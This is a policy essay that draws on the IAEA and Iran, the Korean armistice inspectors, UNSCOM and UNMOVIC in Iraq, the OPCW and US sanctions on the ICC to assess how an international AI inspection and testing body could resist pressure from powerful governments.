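Iran said it suspended cooperation partly because the agency had failed to condemn the June 2025 attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On the first day of the bombing, Grossi told the board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he cited resolutions that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter. He did not give the direct condemnation that Iran wanted. Grossi reports to a board that includes the United States, and his statement was cautious, but it did not endorse the attacks.

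Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued on Iran's behalf that access was "materially impossible" while the threat of attack continued. He noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. This is a reasonable defence for the bombed sites, but a weaker one for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged. It is weakest for the written reports Iran owed, which did not require anyone to enter a damaged site.

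Iran may have had a better reason for withholding the reports. The board had asked Grossi to include the uranium's locations in his own reports, which the American delegation would read, so a truthful answer from Iran could have given the United States a list of targets. Governments that register their military data centres with an AI agency would have the same worry, especially if a rival sat on its board.

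Najafi also called the draft resolution of September 2026 a "political tool". The United States, which had bombed Iran, sponsored it with Britain, France and Germany. Alvira answers such accusations by distinguishing the agency's technical staff, who establish the facts, from the board, whose decisions can be political. The distinction is real, but it will do little to reassure a government that the board condemns.

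Najafi argued on legal grounds that the agency had never proved that Iran diverted nuclear material. That standard of proof is too high, because a country could avoid any finding by keeping inspectors out. The uranium traces had also been in dispute for years before the bombing.

The agency's board does not seem to have rushed to punish Iran. Under the agency's statute it "shall report" non-compliance, yet it put off the report three times after June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a joint statement by Iran, Russia and China that the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

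Russia and China could not stop the agency's board from referring Iran to the UN Security Council, but they can veto new sanctions there. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". The agency followed almost the same procedure in 2006, but the result was very different because Russia and China were then willing to put pressure on Iran.

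In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left the agency knowing much less about the uranium.

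### The exemption for nuclear-armed states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They have offered the agency access to some of their civilian plants, and it selects a few of these to inspect, but their weapons programmes are off limits. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites. Iran has to declare all its nuclear material, an obligation that does not apply to the United States or Israel, both of which have bombed it.

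Resentment of this inequality dates from the agency's founding. At the 1956 conference, several developing countries compared the proposed safeguards to neo-colonialism. The Indian delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" could dominate any country that accepted the agency's help. The first board was to have 23 members.

Some people argue that the agency works because it hardly inspects the great powers, and there is good evidence that this exemption helped to create it. The 1946 plan to take dangerous nuclear plants away from the great powers failed, but they joined the 1957 agency, which left their weapons alone. From the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Fischer credits their cooperation with keeping Cold War quarrels out of the agency's meetings after 1963.

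But the great powers have sometimes accepted inspectors. Washington and Moscow later let each other's inspectors visit missile sites, because each gained as much access as it gave. The United States also opened civilian plants to the agency, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not disadvantage their industries. These visits did not threaten the American arsenal, so they are weak evidence that Washington would accept an outside inspector at its most sensitive sites.

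It is also hard to say how much of the agency's good record comes from its inspections. By Fischer's count, 40 to 50 countries could make a simple nuclear device, and most have political reasons not to. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, and some would be less safe with a bomb. Inspections help such a country prove its good intentions to its neighbours. They are much less effective against a government that wants a bomb and has the support of a permanent member of the Security Council.

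An AI agency could not copy the exemption and still do its main job. According to Epoch AI, the United States and China have received about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022. If the agency exempted them, it would inspect less than a fifth of the new capacity and almost none of the frontier developers.

The bargain behind the exemption would not work for AI either. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb and wanted to keep it from other countries. In AI, Washington and Beijing worry mostly about each other, so inspecting countries such as Brazil and South Korea would do little to reassure them. They would need to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the missile treaties. The Soviet offer of 1947 is a closer precedent for this than the IAEA, which opened in 1957.

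The IAEA's board might still be worth copying. Suppose an AI agency with the same rules found signs of a secret training run in Nevada. The United States would have a seat on the board but no veto, so 18 of the 35 members could find the country in breach and publish the finding. The United States could then veto any Security Council sanctions. But other governments could use the official finding, from a body in which the United States had taken part, to decide whether to admit the model to their own markets.

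## Inspectors lent by neutral states in Korea and by great powers in Iraq

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but two other inspectorates borrowed theirs from governments and failed for almost opposite reasons. In Korea in the 1950s, officers from four smaller countries could not make either side show them anything important. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors had the support of the Security Council and American spy planes and found a great deal, but American intelligence agencies reportedly used the inspectors' equipment to listen to the Iraqi army.

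### How each side chose its neutrals

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the Korean War without settling it. The American-led UN Command in the South and the North Korean and Chinese forces in the North each feared that the other would use the pause to rearm. Under "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), both sides could replace soldiers only one for one, and worn-out weapons only piece for piece with the same type. All replacements had to enter through ten named places, five on each side.

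A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission would watch those places. UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

This produced a commission split two against two, with no casting vote. The inspection teams were also evenly split. Ten teams were stationed at the named places, and ten more waited near Panmunjom, on the dividing line, to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Their findings went to a second commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. An inspector who disagreed with his team could report alone, but under the armistice such a report was "informational only".

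The two sides split the cost equally. Each also provided drivers, interpreters and communications in its own territory, so inspectors in North Korea could have to question a stationmaster through a North Korean interpreter. Poland and Czechoslovakia needed less of this help because they each sent about 300 people to run their own supplies and communications. Sweden sent 75 people and Switzerland 96, and both relied on the armies they were inspecting.

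### Apples and fighter planes

In the North, the teams could check only transports that the authorities had announced, and had to give two hours' notice. They could not see original shipping documents. At Manpo, a railway station on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the North's declaration exactly. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) also describes a visit that November by Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, to the station at Sinuiju, where his party of about 30 people found many boxes of apples.

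UN Command suspected the weapons were arriving elsewhere. In October 1953 it asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, where it believed the North had brought in fighter planes in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the inspection. When a team got there, it saw many new combat aircraft but no crates, and the North Koreans would not produce the logbooks that might have shown when the planes had arrived. The Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the planes had been there since the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign that, so the commission reported nothing.

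A British minister told Parliament in 1954 that the commission could be obstructed in three ways: a tied vote could stop an inspection, the North could restrict what a team saw, and two members could prevent an agreed report. He said the case at Uiju had involved all three to some degree. He also compared what each side had reported by the end of February 1954, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

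| Reported movement | UN Command | Northern side |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft brought in | 2,434 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft taken out | 2,838 | 0 |
| Weapons brought in | 8,189 | 1 |
| Weapons taken out | 57,548 | 9 |
| Troops arriving | 180,364 | 9,836 |
| Troops leaving | 214,424 | 23,699 |

An army that rotates its troops less often has fewer arrivals to report, but it is hard to believe that a force of this size brought in only one weapon in seven months. Britain fought on the UN side, so its account is partisan. But Czechoslovak officials had little reason to invent complaints about North Korea, and Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* says they also reported internally that it gave false information and insufficient help.

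The South became obstructive too. In April 1954 UN Command stopped showing inspectors original documents and began letting them inspect troop rotations only if they applied first. The South Korean government had never accepted the commission as neutral. Around New Year 1955 its police chief advised the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave "peacefully", because he could not guarantee their safety.

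Even honest cooperation at the ten places would have left large gaps. Grafström thought effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on both sides.

### The end of the inspections

The Swedes and Swiss soon wanted to stop. In April 1954 the Swedish general Paul Mohn recommended abolishing the commission, and that December Sweden's UN ambassador complained that it was tying up many qualified people in an impossible task. But neither country would leave unless both sides agreed. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records the American view that the two countries were unlikely to threaten to withdraw because this might jeopardise their neutrality. Such a threat was probably the strongest pressure they could have applied.

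The United States had its own reason for wanting the inspectors gone: American commanders wanted to bring in newer weapons. UN Command believed that the North was modernising its forces while UN Command's own equipment became obsolete. In May 1956 American officials told their allies that they would suspend the inspections for as long as the other side broke the rules, as a party to a contract might do. Belgium opposed any unilateral action that appeared to depart from the armistice. Canada, which was helping to supervise another armistice in Indochina, feared that others would follow the example.

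UN Command announced the suspension on 31 May. All four members of the commission agreed to a provisional withdrawal, and by 12 June the last teams were back in Panmunjom. The armistice required both sides to agree to any change, so Jonsson considers the suspension a violation. A year later UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, and the United States prepared to bring in nuclear arms.

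### What the commission still does

After the inspections ended, both sides wanted the commission to stay because it no longer hindered their rearmament and its presence showed that the armistice was still in force. Northern officers told the Swedish delegation privately that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. They were surely exaggerating, since both sides also had large armies to deter an attack.

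North Korea sent the Czechoslovak delegation home in 1993, after Czechoslovakia split up, and forced the Polish delegation out in 1995. The commission's remaining five Swiss and five Swedish officers are on the southern side and now check only that side, at its invitation. They inspect guard posts and weapon positions, observe military exercises and investigate suspected violations, according to SWISSINT, the Swiss army's peacekeeping centre. Observing exercises became part of their job in 2005, when the American general in charge of UN Command asked them to check that the exercises were defensive, Stars and Stripes (2007) reported. *UNC observes North West Islands artillery exercise* (Trembath, 2025) describes how they oversaw the observation of an artillery exercise on islands near North Korea in December 2025.

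Poland never gave up its seat, and it met Sweden and Switzerland in Warsaw in April 2026. Their *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States* calls the commission's role in maintaining the armistice "crucial". Poland and Sweden have joined NATO, but they still count as neutral under the 1953 definition because their forces did not fight in Korea.

North Korea does not seem to treat even Switzerland as a disinterested party. Switzerland reopened its diplomatic office in Pyongyang in autumn 2026 (Swissinfo, *Cassis to visit North Korea as Swiss mission reopens*, 2026). Within weeks, North Korea gave the head of the office 48 hours to leave because Switzerland had imposed sanctions on a North Korean children's camp (The Korea Times, *N. Korea expels Swiss diplomat over sanctions weeks after office reopening*, 2026). A state due for inspection could likewise expel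 an AI agency's staff if the agency's host country joined other governments' sanctions.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) started with much more power. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, to eliminate the country's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, which had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, handled the nuclear part. Iraq could not export oil freely until it had disarmed, and American aircraft were stationed nearby.

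UNSCOM achieved far more in Iraq than the inspectors in Korea had. It supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1995 it confronted Iraq with evidence that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, and Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM demolished the main biological weapons factory the following year.

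UNSCOM could not have inspected Iraq with its own resources. Iraq hid documents and equipment, and sometimes moved them just before the inspectors arrived. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies, so it depended on governments for tips about where to look. The United States lent it U-2 spy planes with American pilots. Most of UNSCOM's experts were also on loan from governments, which kept paying them.

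### The antennas in the relay stations

UNSCOM also had to make sure Iraq did not restart its weapons programs. From 1993 it installed cameras at factories and research sites, and the system grew to cover more than 300 places. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

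American technicians built and maintained the relays. According to Gellman (1999), who drew on documents and anonymous officials for the Washington Post, the technicians were intelligence agents who hid extra antennas in the stations. They placed some of the stations near important junctions in the Iraqi army's communications network. The antennas could pick up microwave messages, which travel in narrow beams that aircraft and satellites rarely catch. Most of the messages were ordinary military traffic, which was valuable to American war planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

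UNSCOM already had a separate eavesdropping operation, known to its leaders, that used commercial scanners to listen to Iraqi security forces directing the hiding of weapons by radio. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that when newspapers revealed this operation in January 1999, American officials described the intelligence they had received as a by-product of the inspectors' work. That defence did not apply to the hidden antennas. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that the antennas served a purpose outside UNSCOM's mandate and that UNSCOM did not know about them.

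An American official told Gellman that Washington had wanted a second source in case it lost the first, which it shared with a multinational body. Washington did not inform Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The CIA did notify their American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. UNSCOM had a chairman from a neutral country throughout the installation, but this did not prevent it.

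Ekeus doubted the story, saying that the relays stood outdoors under Iraqi control and that Iraqi agents kept dismantling them and would have noticed anything odd. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House would not repeat earlier denials that the United States had placed agents on UN teams. The story is probably right in its main points, though the American government never confirmed the details.

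By then the inspections were over. In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing his teams, and President Bill Clinton announced air strikes. Butler withdrew the inspectors for their safety before American and British aircraft attacked. FAIR, an American media watchdog, later complained that newspapers kept misreporting this sequence. Iraq did not expel the inspectors, but it refused to let them back in. The revelations of 1999 made it easier for Iraq to defend that refusal, since it had been calling the inspectors spies for years.

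### A successor with its own staff

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Blix had led the IAEA during its failure in Iraq.

The UN employed the staff of the new body, UNMOVIC, and paid for its work with a share of Iraq's oil revenue, which the UN controlled, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. UNMOVIC also took over most of the training from governments. The Arms Control Association reports that Blix promised intelligence would flow strictly "one way". Governments could give UNMOVIC tips but would get no intelligence in return.

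| Question | Korean commission, 1953–1956 | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site? | Each side, in its own territory | Iraq, under threat of sanctions and force | The same |
| Who controls supplies and knowledge? | The two sides supply transport, interpreters and records | Governments lend experts, aircraft and intelligence | UNMOVIC has its own experts; governments still supply intelligence |
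| Who pays and appoints? | The two sides share the cost, and each nominates two members | The UN appoints the head; governments pay most of the experts they lend | The UN appoints and employs the staff, with Iraqi oil money |
| Who can refuse or leave at low cost? | Either side | Iraq only at the risk of attack; the United States can withdraw its help | Iraq until 2002; the United States can act without waiting for results |

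UNMOVIC's independent staff and better rules for intelligence were not enough to get its inspectors into Iraq, which refused to admit them for nearly three years, so the new rules at first went untested. RFE/RL reported that in June 2001 UNMOVIC's staff were still working from UNSCOM's old files. The Security Council had adopted the founding resolution with four abstentions, including those of Russia, China and France, so Iraq had reason to think it could wait.

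Iraq admitted inspectors from the UN commission UNMOVIC in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. By late January UNMOVIC had a staff of 260, including about 100 inspectors, and had carried out around 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Its head, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had given prompt access with one exception, but he was less satisfied with its answers about old weapons. The inspectors found that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range, and they supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

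The inspectors also checked sites that foreign intelligence services had suggested. Blix later said these tips led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. American investigators searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles either. In 2004, a US Senate committee concluded that the pre-war intelligence had been seriously wrong.

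UNMOVIC's rules therefore passed one part of the test. Its inspectors did not adopt the conclusions of the governments that gave them tips, even under great pressure, and their findings were more accurate than American intelligence. If UNMOVIC had depended on experts lent by Washington, it would have had more trouble resisting that pressure, or at least convincing others that it had resisted.

The evidence on spying is weaker. No scandal like the relay stations has emerged, but the inspections lasted less than four months, and the antennas had stayed secret for much longer. A promise not to pass on intelligence also does not stop a government from taking it. Blix later said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home.

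The rules did not reduce UNMOVIC's dependence on American power. The threat of an American invasion got the inspectors into Iraq, but the United States invaded before they had finished. Inspectors without a powerful backer can be shut out, as in Korea, but a backer strong enough to get them in can also use them for its own purposes or ignore what they find. The UN closed UNMOVIC in 2007, and a proposal for a permanent inspectorate that could work in other countries failed, according to The Herald.

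### Evaluators who borrow from one country's laboratories

The Korean voting rule would be the easiest mistake for an AI agency to avoid. If the United States and China each nominated two countries to decide on inspections of data centres, and each inspection needed a majority, either pair could block it. The agency could instead let inspections go ahead unless a majority voted to stop them, so a tied vote would not block one. In Korea, that rule would have let a team reach Uiju much sooner, although the team still could not have made the North Koreans produce the logbooks.

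An agreement might also closely follow the armistice's rule on replacing weapons by freezing each country's stock of AI chips and letting it replace a broken chip only with one of the same type. But manufacturers stop making old chips after a few years, so a country that obeyed would end up with failing machines while a country that cheated bought new ones. The agreement could instead limit total computing power and let an owner replace four old chips with one new chip that is four times as fast.

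Borrowed equipment is harder to deal with. Suppose the evaluator in Uruguay has to monitor a data centre near Shanghai, and American engineers supply the network taps because they make the best ones. The taps might secretly copy the model's weights, and the evaluator's director might know no more about it than Ekeus did. Chinese technicians could take the taps apart, but that might not be enough, since Iraqi technicians had access to the relay stations for years. The evaluator would need its own engineers to compare each device with an agreed design, and the right to destroy a random sample during inspection.

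Staff on loan cause a similar problem even if none of them are spies. An American official said in January 1999 that experts who had served with UNSCOM were of course debriefed when they came home. An engineer who spent six months testing a Chinese model and then returned to OpenAI would still know how it worked. The equivalent of UNMOVIC's staffing rule would be to employ evaluators permanently and require a waiting period before they could join a developer. That would be expensive, because the evaluator would have to compete with AI companies' salaries and also pay former staff during the waiting period.

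A one-way rule for information would need at least one exception. If testers discovered that a Chinese model could break into hospital computers through an unknown flaw, the hospitals' software suppliers would need to know about it, and some of them would be American. The agreement should therefore list what the evaluator may pass on, and to whom. Without the list, staff would have to choose between breaking the rule and leaving the hospitals exposed.

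These rules would not give an evaluator access to models. Once UNMOVIC was in Iraq, it could search a warehouse without American help, but an AI evaluator with its own staff and budget would still need the developers' cooperation, as the British institute does.

The evaluator should also keep a record of how often each government's tips about secret data centres are right. Suppose the United States names 20 buildings in China, and inspectors who would recognise a data centre find none. If each tip had an independent 30% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 were wrong would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The inspectors should then trust American tips much less, unless China had been warned and had time to clear the buildings. They should also ask where the tips came from, because all 20 may come from the same mistaken informant.

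## Pressure on international bodies in New York and The Hague

Even an inspectorate with permanent staff and strict rules about intelligence needs a building, a bank account and an email system. The United Nations depends on the United States to let visitors reach its headquarters in New York, and American officials have repeatedly refused visas to people due to speak there. Two organisations in The Hague have had more trouble with other governments than with their Dutch host. Those governments have forced out a director, tried to break into a network and cut a court off from its suppliers.

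### Entry to New York

The UN headquarters agreement of 1947 obliges the United States to let delegates and invited guests travel to the headquarters district in Manhattan. The United States must do this whatever its relations with the visitor's government, and must grant visas "as promptly as possible".

Congress approved the agreement with a proviso that nothing in it should weaken the American right to protect the country's security. The United States treats this as permission to refuse visas, but the UN has never accepted that reading. Lawyers at the United Nations (1953) warned Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld that if Washington could cancel the right of entry on security grounds, it could cancel any other right in the agreement. Hammarskjöld accepted only that the United States could exclude someone if there was clear and convincing evidence that the trip was a cover for activities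 against American security. American officials promised to consult him in serious cases.

In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), applied for a visa to speak to the General Assembly. The State Department refused because of the PLO's links to terrorism. The UN's legal counsel rejected this in a statement in the *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (United Nations, 1988). He pointed out that Arafat wanted to visit only the headquarters district, which even Congress's proviso exempted. The State Department had not claimed that Arafat would do anything dangerous in New York, and it had not consulted the Secretary-General.

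The Assembly voted by 151 to 2 to call the refusal a violation (UN General Assembly, *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, 1988). The United States replied the next day that it saw no reason to change its decision. The Assembly then voted by 154 to 2, with only Israel and the United States against, to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva from 13 to 15 December (UN General Assembly, *43/49. Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, 1988). Arafat gave his speech, and on 14 December, after he renounced terrorism in terms that Washington accepted, the United States opened talks with the PLO.

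The move was fairly easy because the UN already had an assembly hall in Geneva and Switzerland was willing to admit Arafat. An AI testing centre could not relocate for three days like that. Duplicating the 48,000-chip centre considered earlier would cost about $1.4 billion in chips alone.

### Arbitration and video speeches

The formal remedy is arbitration, which the UN had tried to use earlier in 1988. Congress had ordered the closure of the PLO's mission in New York, and the International Court of Justice (1988) advised that the headquarters agreement obliged the United States to arbitrate, but it did not. The mission stayed open because an American federal judge ruled that June that the new law did not apply to it, and the government chose not to appeal. No visa dispute appears to have reached an arbitration panel since.

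Refusals have continued. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, who was wanted for war crimes, did not get a visa in 2013, according to Global Issues' *The Day the UN General Assembly Abandoned its New York City Home* (2022). The article adds that Kim Il Sung of North Korea, Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Hafez al-Assad of Syria never addressed the UN and may never have applied for visas. A count of refused visas therefore probably understates the host's influence over who attends.

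In August 2025 the United States revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and 80 other officials (Lee, 2025, *U.S. revokes visas of Palestinian president, other officials*). This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let him speak by video (United Nations, 2025). Washington refused him again in September 2026. The Assembly's second vote, 152 to 3, also covers other UN meetings during 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *UN allows Palestinian president to again speak via video*).

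One of the State Department's reasons in 2026 was that Palestinian officials had pursued cases against Israel at international tribunals. The United States, which hosts the UN, was therefore punishing a delegation partly for using other international bodies.

Video can replace attendance for only some jobs. Abbas could deliver his speech by video, and the Palestinian diplomats already in New York could negotiate in the corridors. An AI agency could let an excluded board member vote from home. But a Chinese engineer assigned to check the locks and wiring of a testing centre in California could hardly do so over a video call.

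### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons. Its members unanimously re-elected its first director, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2000, but two years later the United States demanded that he step down.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging money and alienating staff and governments. He said the real reason was that he had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. OPCW inspectors would then have gone to Iraq while Washington was making its case for war. Both explanations may be partly true. The organisation did have serious money problems, although late payments by members, including the United States, contributed to them.

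Bustani refused to resign, and a no-confidence motion in the executive council failed. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, then made clear that its contribution was at risk if he stayed. In April 2002 a special conference of members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and it passed with 87%. But fewer than half of the 98 countries that took part voted for it, and those that did made up only about a third of the membership. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, Bustani would have kept his job. Many governments apparently abstained because they wanted neither to dismiss him nor to annoy Washington.

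In July 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff complaints against many international bodies, ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that officials would be exposed to political pressure if member states could remove them at will. The tribunal awarded him the rest of his salary and €50,000 in further damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year and the invasion of Iraq was over.

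The headquarters agreement with the Netherlands did not help him, because the Dutch authorities had not entered his office or blocked his visa. An AI agency would need protection in its own rules. Its members could list the grounds for dismissing a director and require an independent hearing before the vote, because a ruling 15 months later does little to help an organisation under pressure. The agency would also need a financial reserve. If a member contributing 22% of a $100 million budget stopped paying, $44 million would cover the gap for two years.

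### Russian officers outside the building

The host mattered much more in April 2018, when four Russian military intelligence officers parked a rented car at a hotel next to the OPCW. An antenna in the boot pointed at the building, apparently to break into its wireless network. The OPCW was then examining the poison used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury.

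Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped them on 13 April. It kept their equipment and put them on a plane to Moscow because they were travelling on diplomatic passports. In October the Dutch government published their names and photographs. Russia said the trip had been routine, but that is hard to reconcile with the antenna found among their equipment.

In 2022, Dutch intelligence also caught a Russian officer who had won an internship at the International Criminal Court under a false Brazilian identity. A host with a weaker security service might have missed both operations, and a successful one would do more harm at a body that held model weights.

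The Netherlands is a small state but also an American ally in NATO, so it had good reason to watch for Russian officers. It is much less certain that it would watch American officers as closely, or publish their photographs if it caught them. China would raise this concern before sending a model to The Hague.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It claims jurisdiction over nationals of its 125 member states, wherever they commit these crimes, and over anyone who commits them on a member's territory. The United States is not a member and wants the court to try only members' nationals. It objects in particular to the court's investigation of American forces in Afghanistan and its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders.

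American hostility to the International Criminal Court dates back to at least 2002, when Congress authorised the president to use all necessary means to free Americans the court detained. Critics called the law the "Hague Invasion Act".

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025) names the 11 judges and prosecutors his government had sanctioned by December. In August 2026 the government sanctioned two more people, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan. On 9 October it sanctioned the entire court, which will cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

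The cut-off is not yet complete. According to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026), a US Treasury licence allows members' contributions, salaries, rent and insurance payments to continue until 7 April 2027, subject to conditions, and other licences cover telecommunications, business software and pensions. These licences keep the court running, but Washington can stop the activities they cover.

The sanctions affect the listed officials well beyond the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said the American company Expedia had cancelled a hotel room he had booked in France. Common Dreams quotes judges' description of being "wiped out economically and socially". Many European bank cards also run on the American networks Visa or Mastercard.

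A European bank may drop the court as a customer even though European law permits the account. Suppose a Dutch bank earns €1 million a year from the court and €500 million from business that requires dollars. If it sees a 1% chance each year that it will lose the dollar business by serving the court, its expected loss is €5 million. Even if its directors admired the court, the bank would give up the account because that loss exceeds the €1 million it earns from it.

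The EU could change this calculation with its blocking statute, which can forbid European companies from complying with particular foreign sanctions. For that to work in this example, the expected fine for leaving would have to exceed €4 million a year. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option". The statute's record is poor. The EU used it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but the French oil company Total and other large firms left Iran anyway.

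### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many people concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court on Washington's orders. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected.

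In both accounts Khan lost the service, but it is unclear who disconnected him. The court may have done it to protect everyone else's access. If so, the fear of losing Microsoft's services was enough to make it act without an order from Washington.

The court has since replaced Microsoft's products with open-source software, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), which cites the news site JusticeInfo. It also stopped using a French insurer and paid staff part of their 2026 salaries early. Diplomats were discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money, and hoped for a solution by mid-February 2027. An account there would be much safer than one at a commercial bank, because the United States could hardly sanction the euro's central bank without harming its own financial system.

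Japan, the court's largest contributor, agreed to pay its 2027 share early. The payment covers nearly two months of the court's spending, according to UA.News' *ICC President Akane to urge states to support court after US sanctions* (2026).

Some services are harder to replace. La Nación's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* reports that a partner organisation withdrew from a project to provide medical care to victims, which delayed the project by more than a year.

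### Whether to give in

The court's members were due to hold their annual meeting at UN headquarters in New York, but in September they moved it to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants out. The meeting opened on 30 November, the same day as the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. The court was therefore still trying cases with a little over four months left on the American licence.

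Members of the International Criminal Court disagreed about whether to offer Washington concessions. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) describes two ideas: exempting soldiers on international missions, and clarifying whether the court can prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries. Diplomats thought members would probably not accept blanket immunity for nationals of those countries. They expected agreement on who should lead talks, but not on reforms.

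The American objection has some force, since the United States never consented to the court. But France can try a tourist who commits murder in Paris, even though the tourist never consented to French courts. Whether a sitting president has immunity is a harder legal question, so member states could clarify it without conceding the rest of the objection.

Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six-month licence an ultimatum and argues that conceding would let the Trump administration decide whom the court may prosecute. A concession may also come too late to help. Changing the court's treaty requires approval by two-thirds of its members and then ratification, and Infokava gives December 2027 as the earliest date for a vote, eight months after the licence expires.

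Akane told the General Assembly that six governments had notified the ICC of their withdrawal by November 2026 and a seventh was preparing to do so, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. Chad cited the United States in its decision to leave.

China and Russia are not defending the court. Human Rights Watch reports that at a summit that autumn, they and the United States declared that such bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". None of the three governments wants an outside body to judge its leaders. An AI agency that named an American or Chinese developer as dangerous might face opposition from all three as well.

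| Question | UN in New York | OPCW | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site? | United States, which also controls entry | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Who controls supplies and knowledge? | Mostly companies in the host country | Member states provide declarations and access | American and European companies; states make arrests and provide much of the evidence |
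| Who pays and appoints? | Members pay; the five permanent Security Council members can veto a Secretary-General | Members, with the United States paying 22% in 2002 | Members, with Japan paying the most |
| Who can refuse or leave at low cost? | The United States can refuse visas | A large donor can withhold money | The United States can stop supplies without being a member |

### What an AI testing body would have to buy

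A headquarters agreement binds the host state but not the companies and donors an international body relies on. Microsoft, a Dutch bank or an American donor each has to consider what its own government or largest market will do. Russia put the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and several judges on its wanted list in 2023, but the court could keep working because it needed little from Russian companies. American sanctions are more damaging because the court used American services every day.

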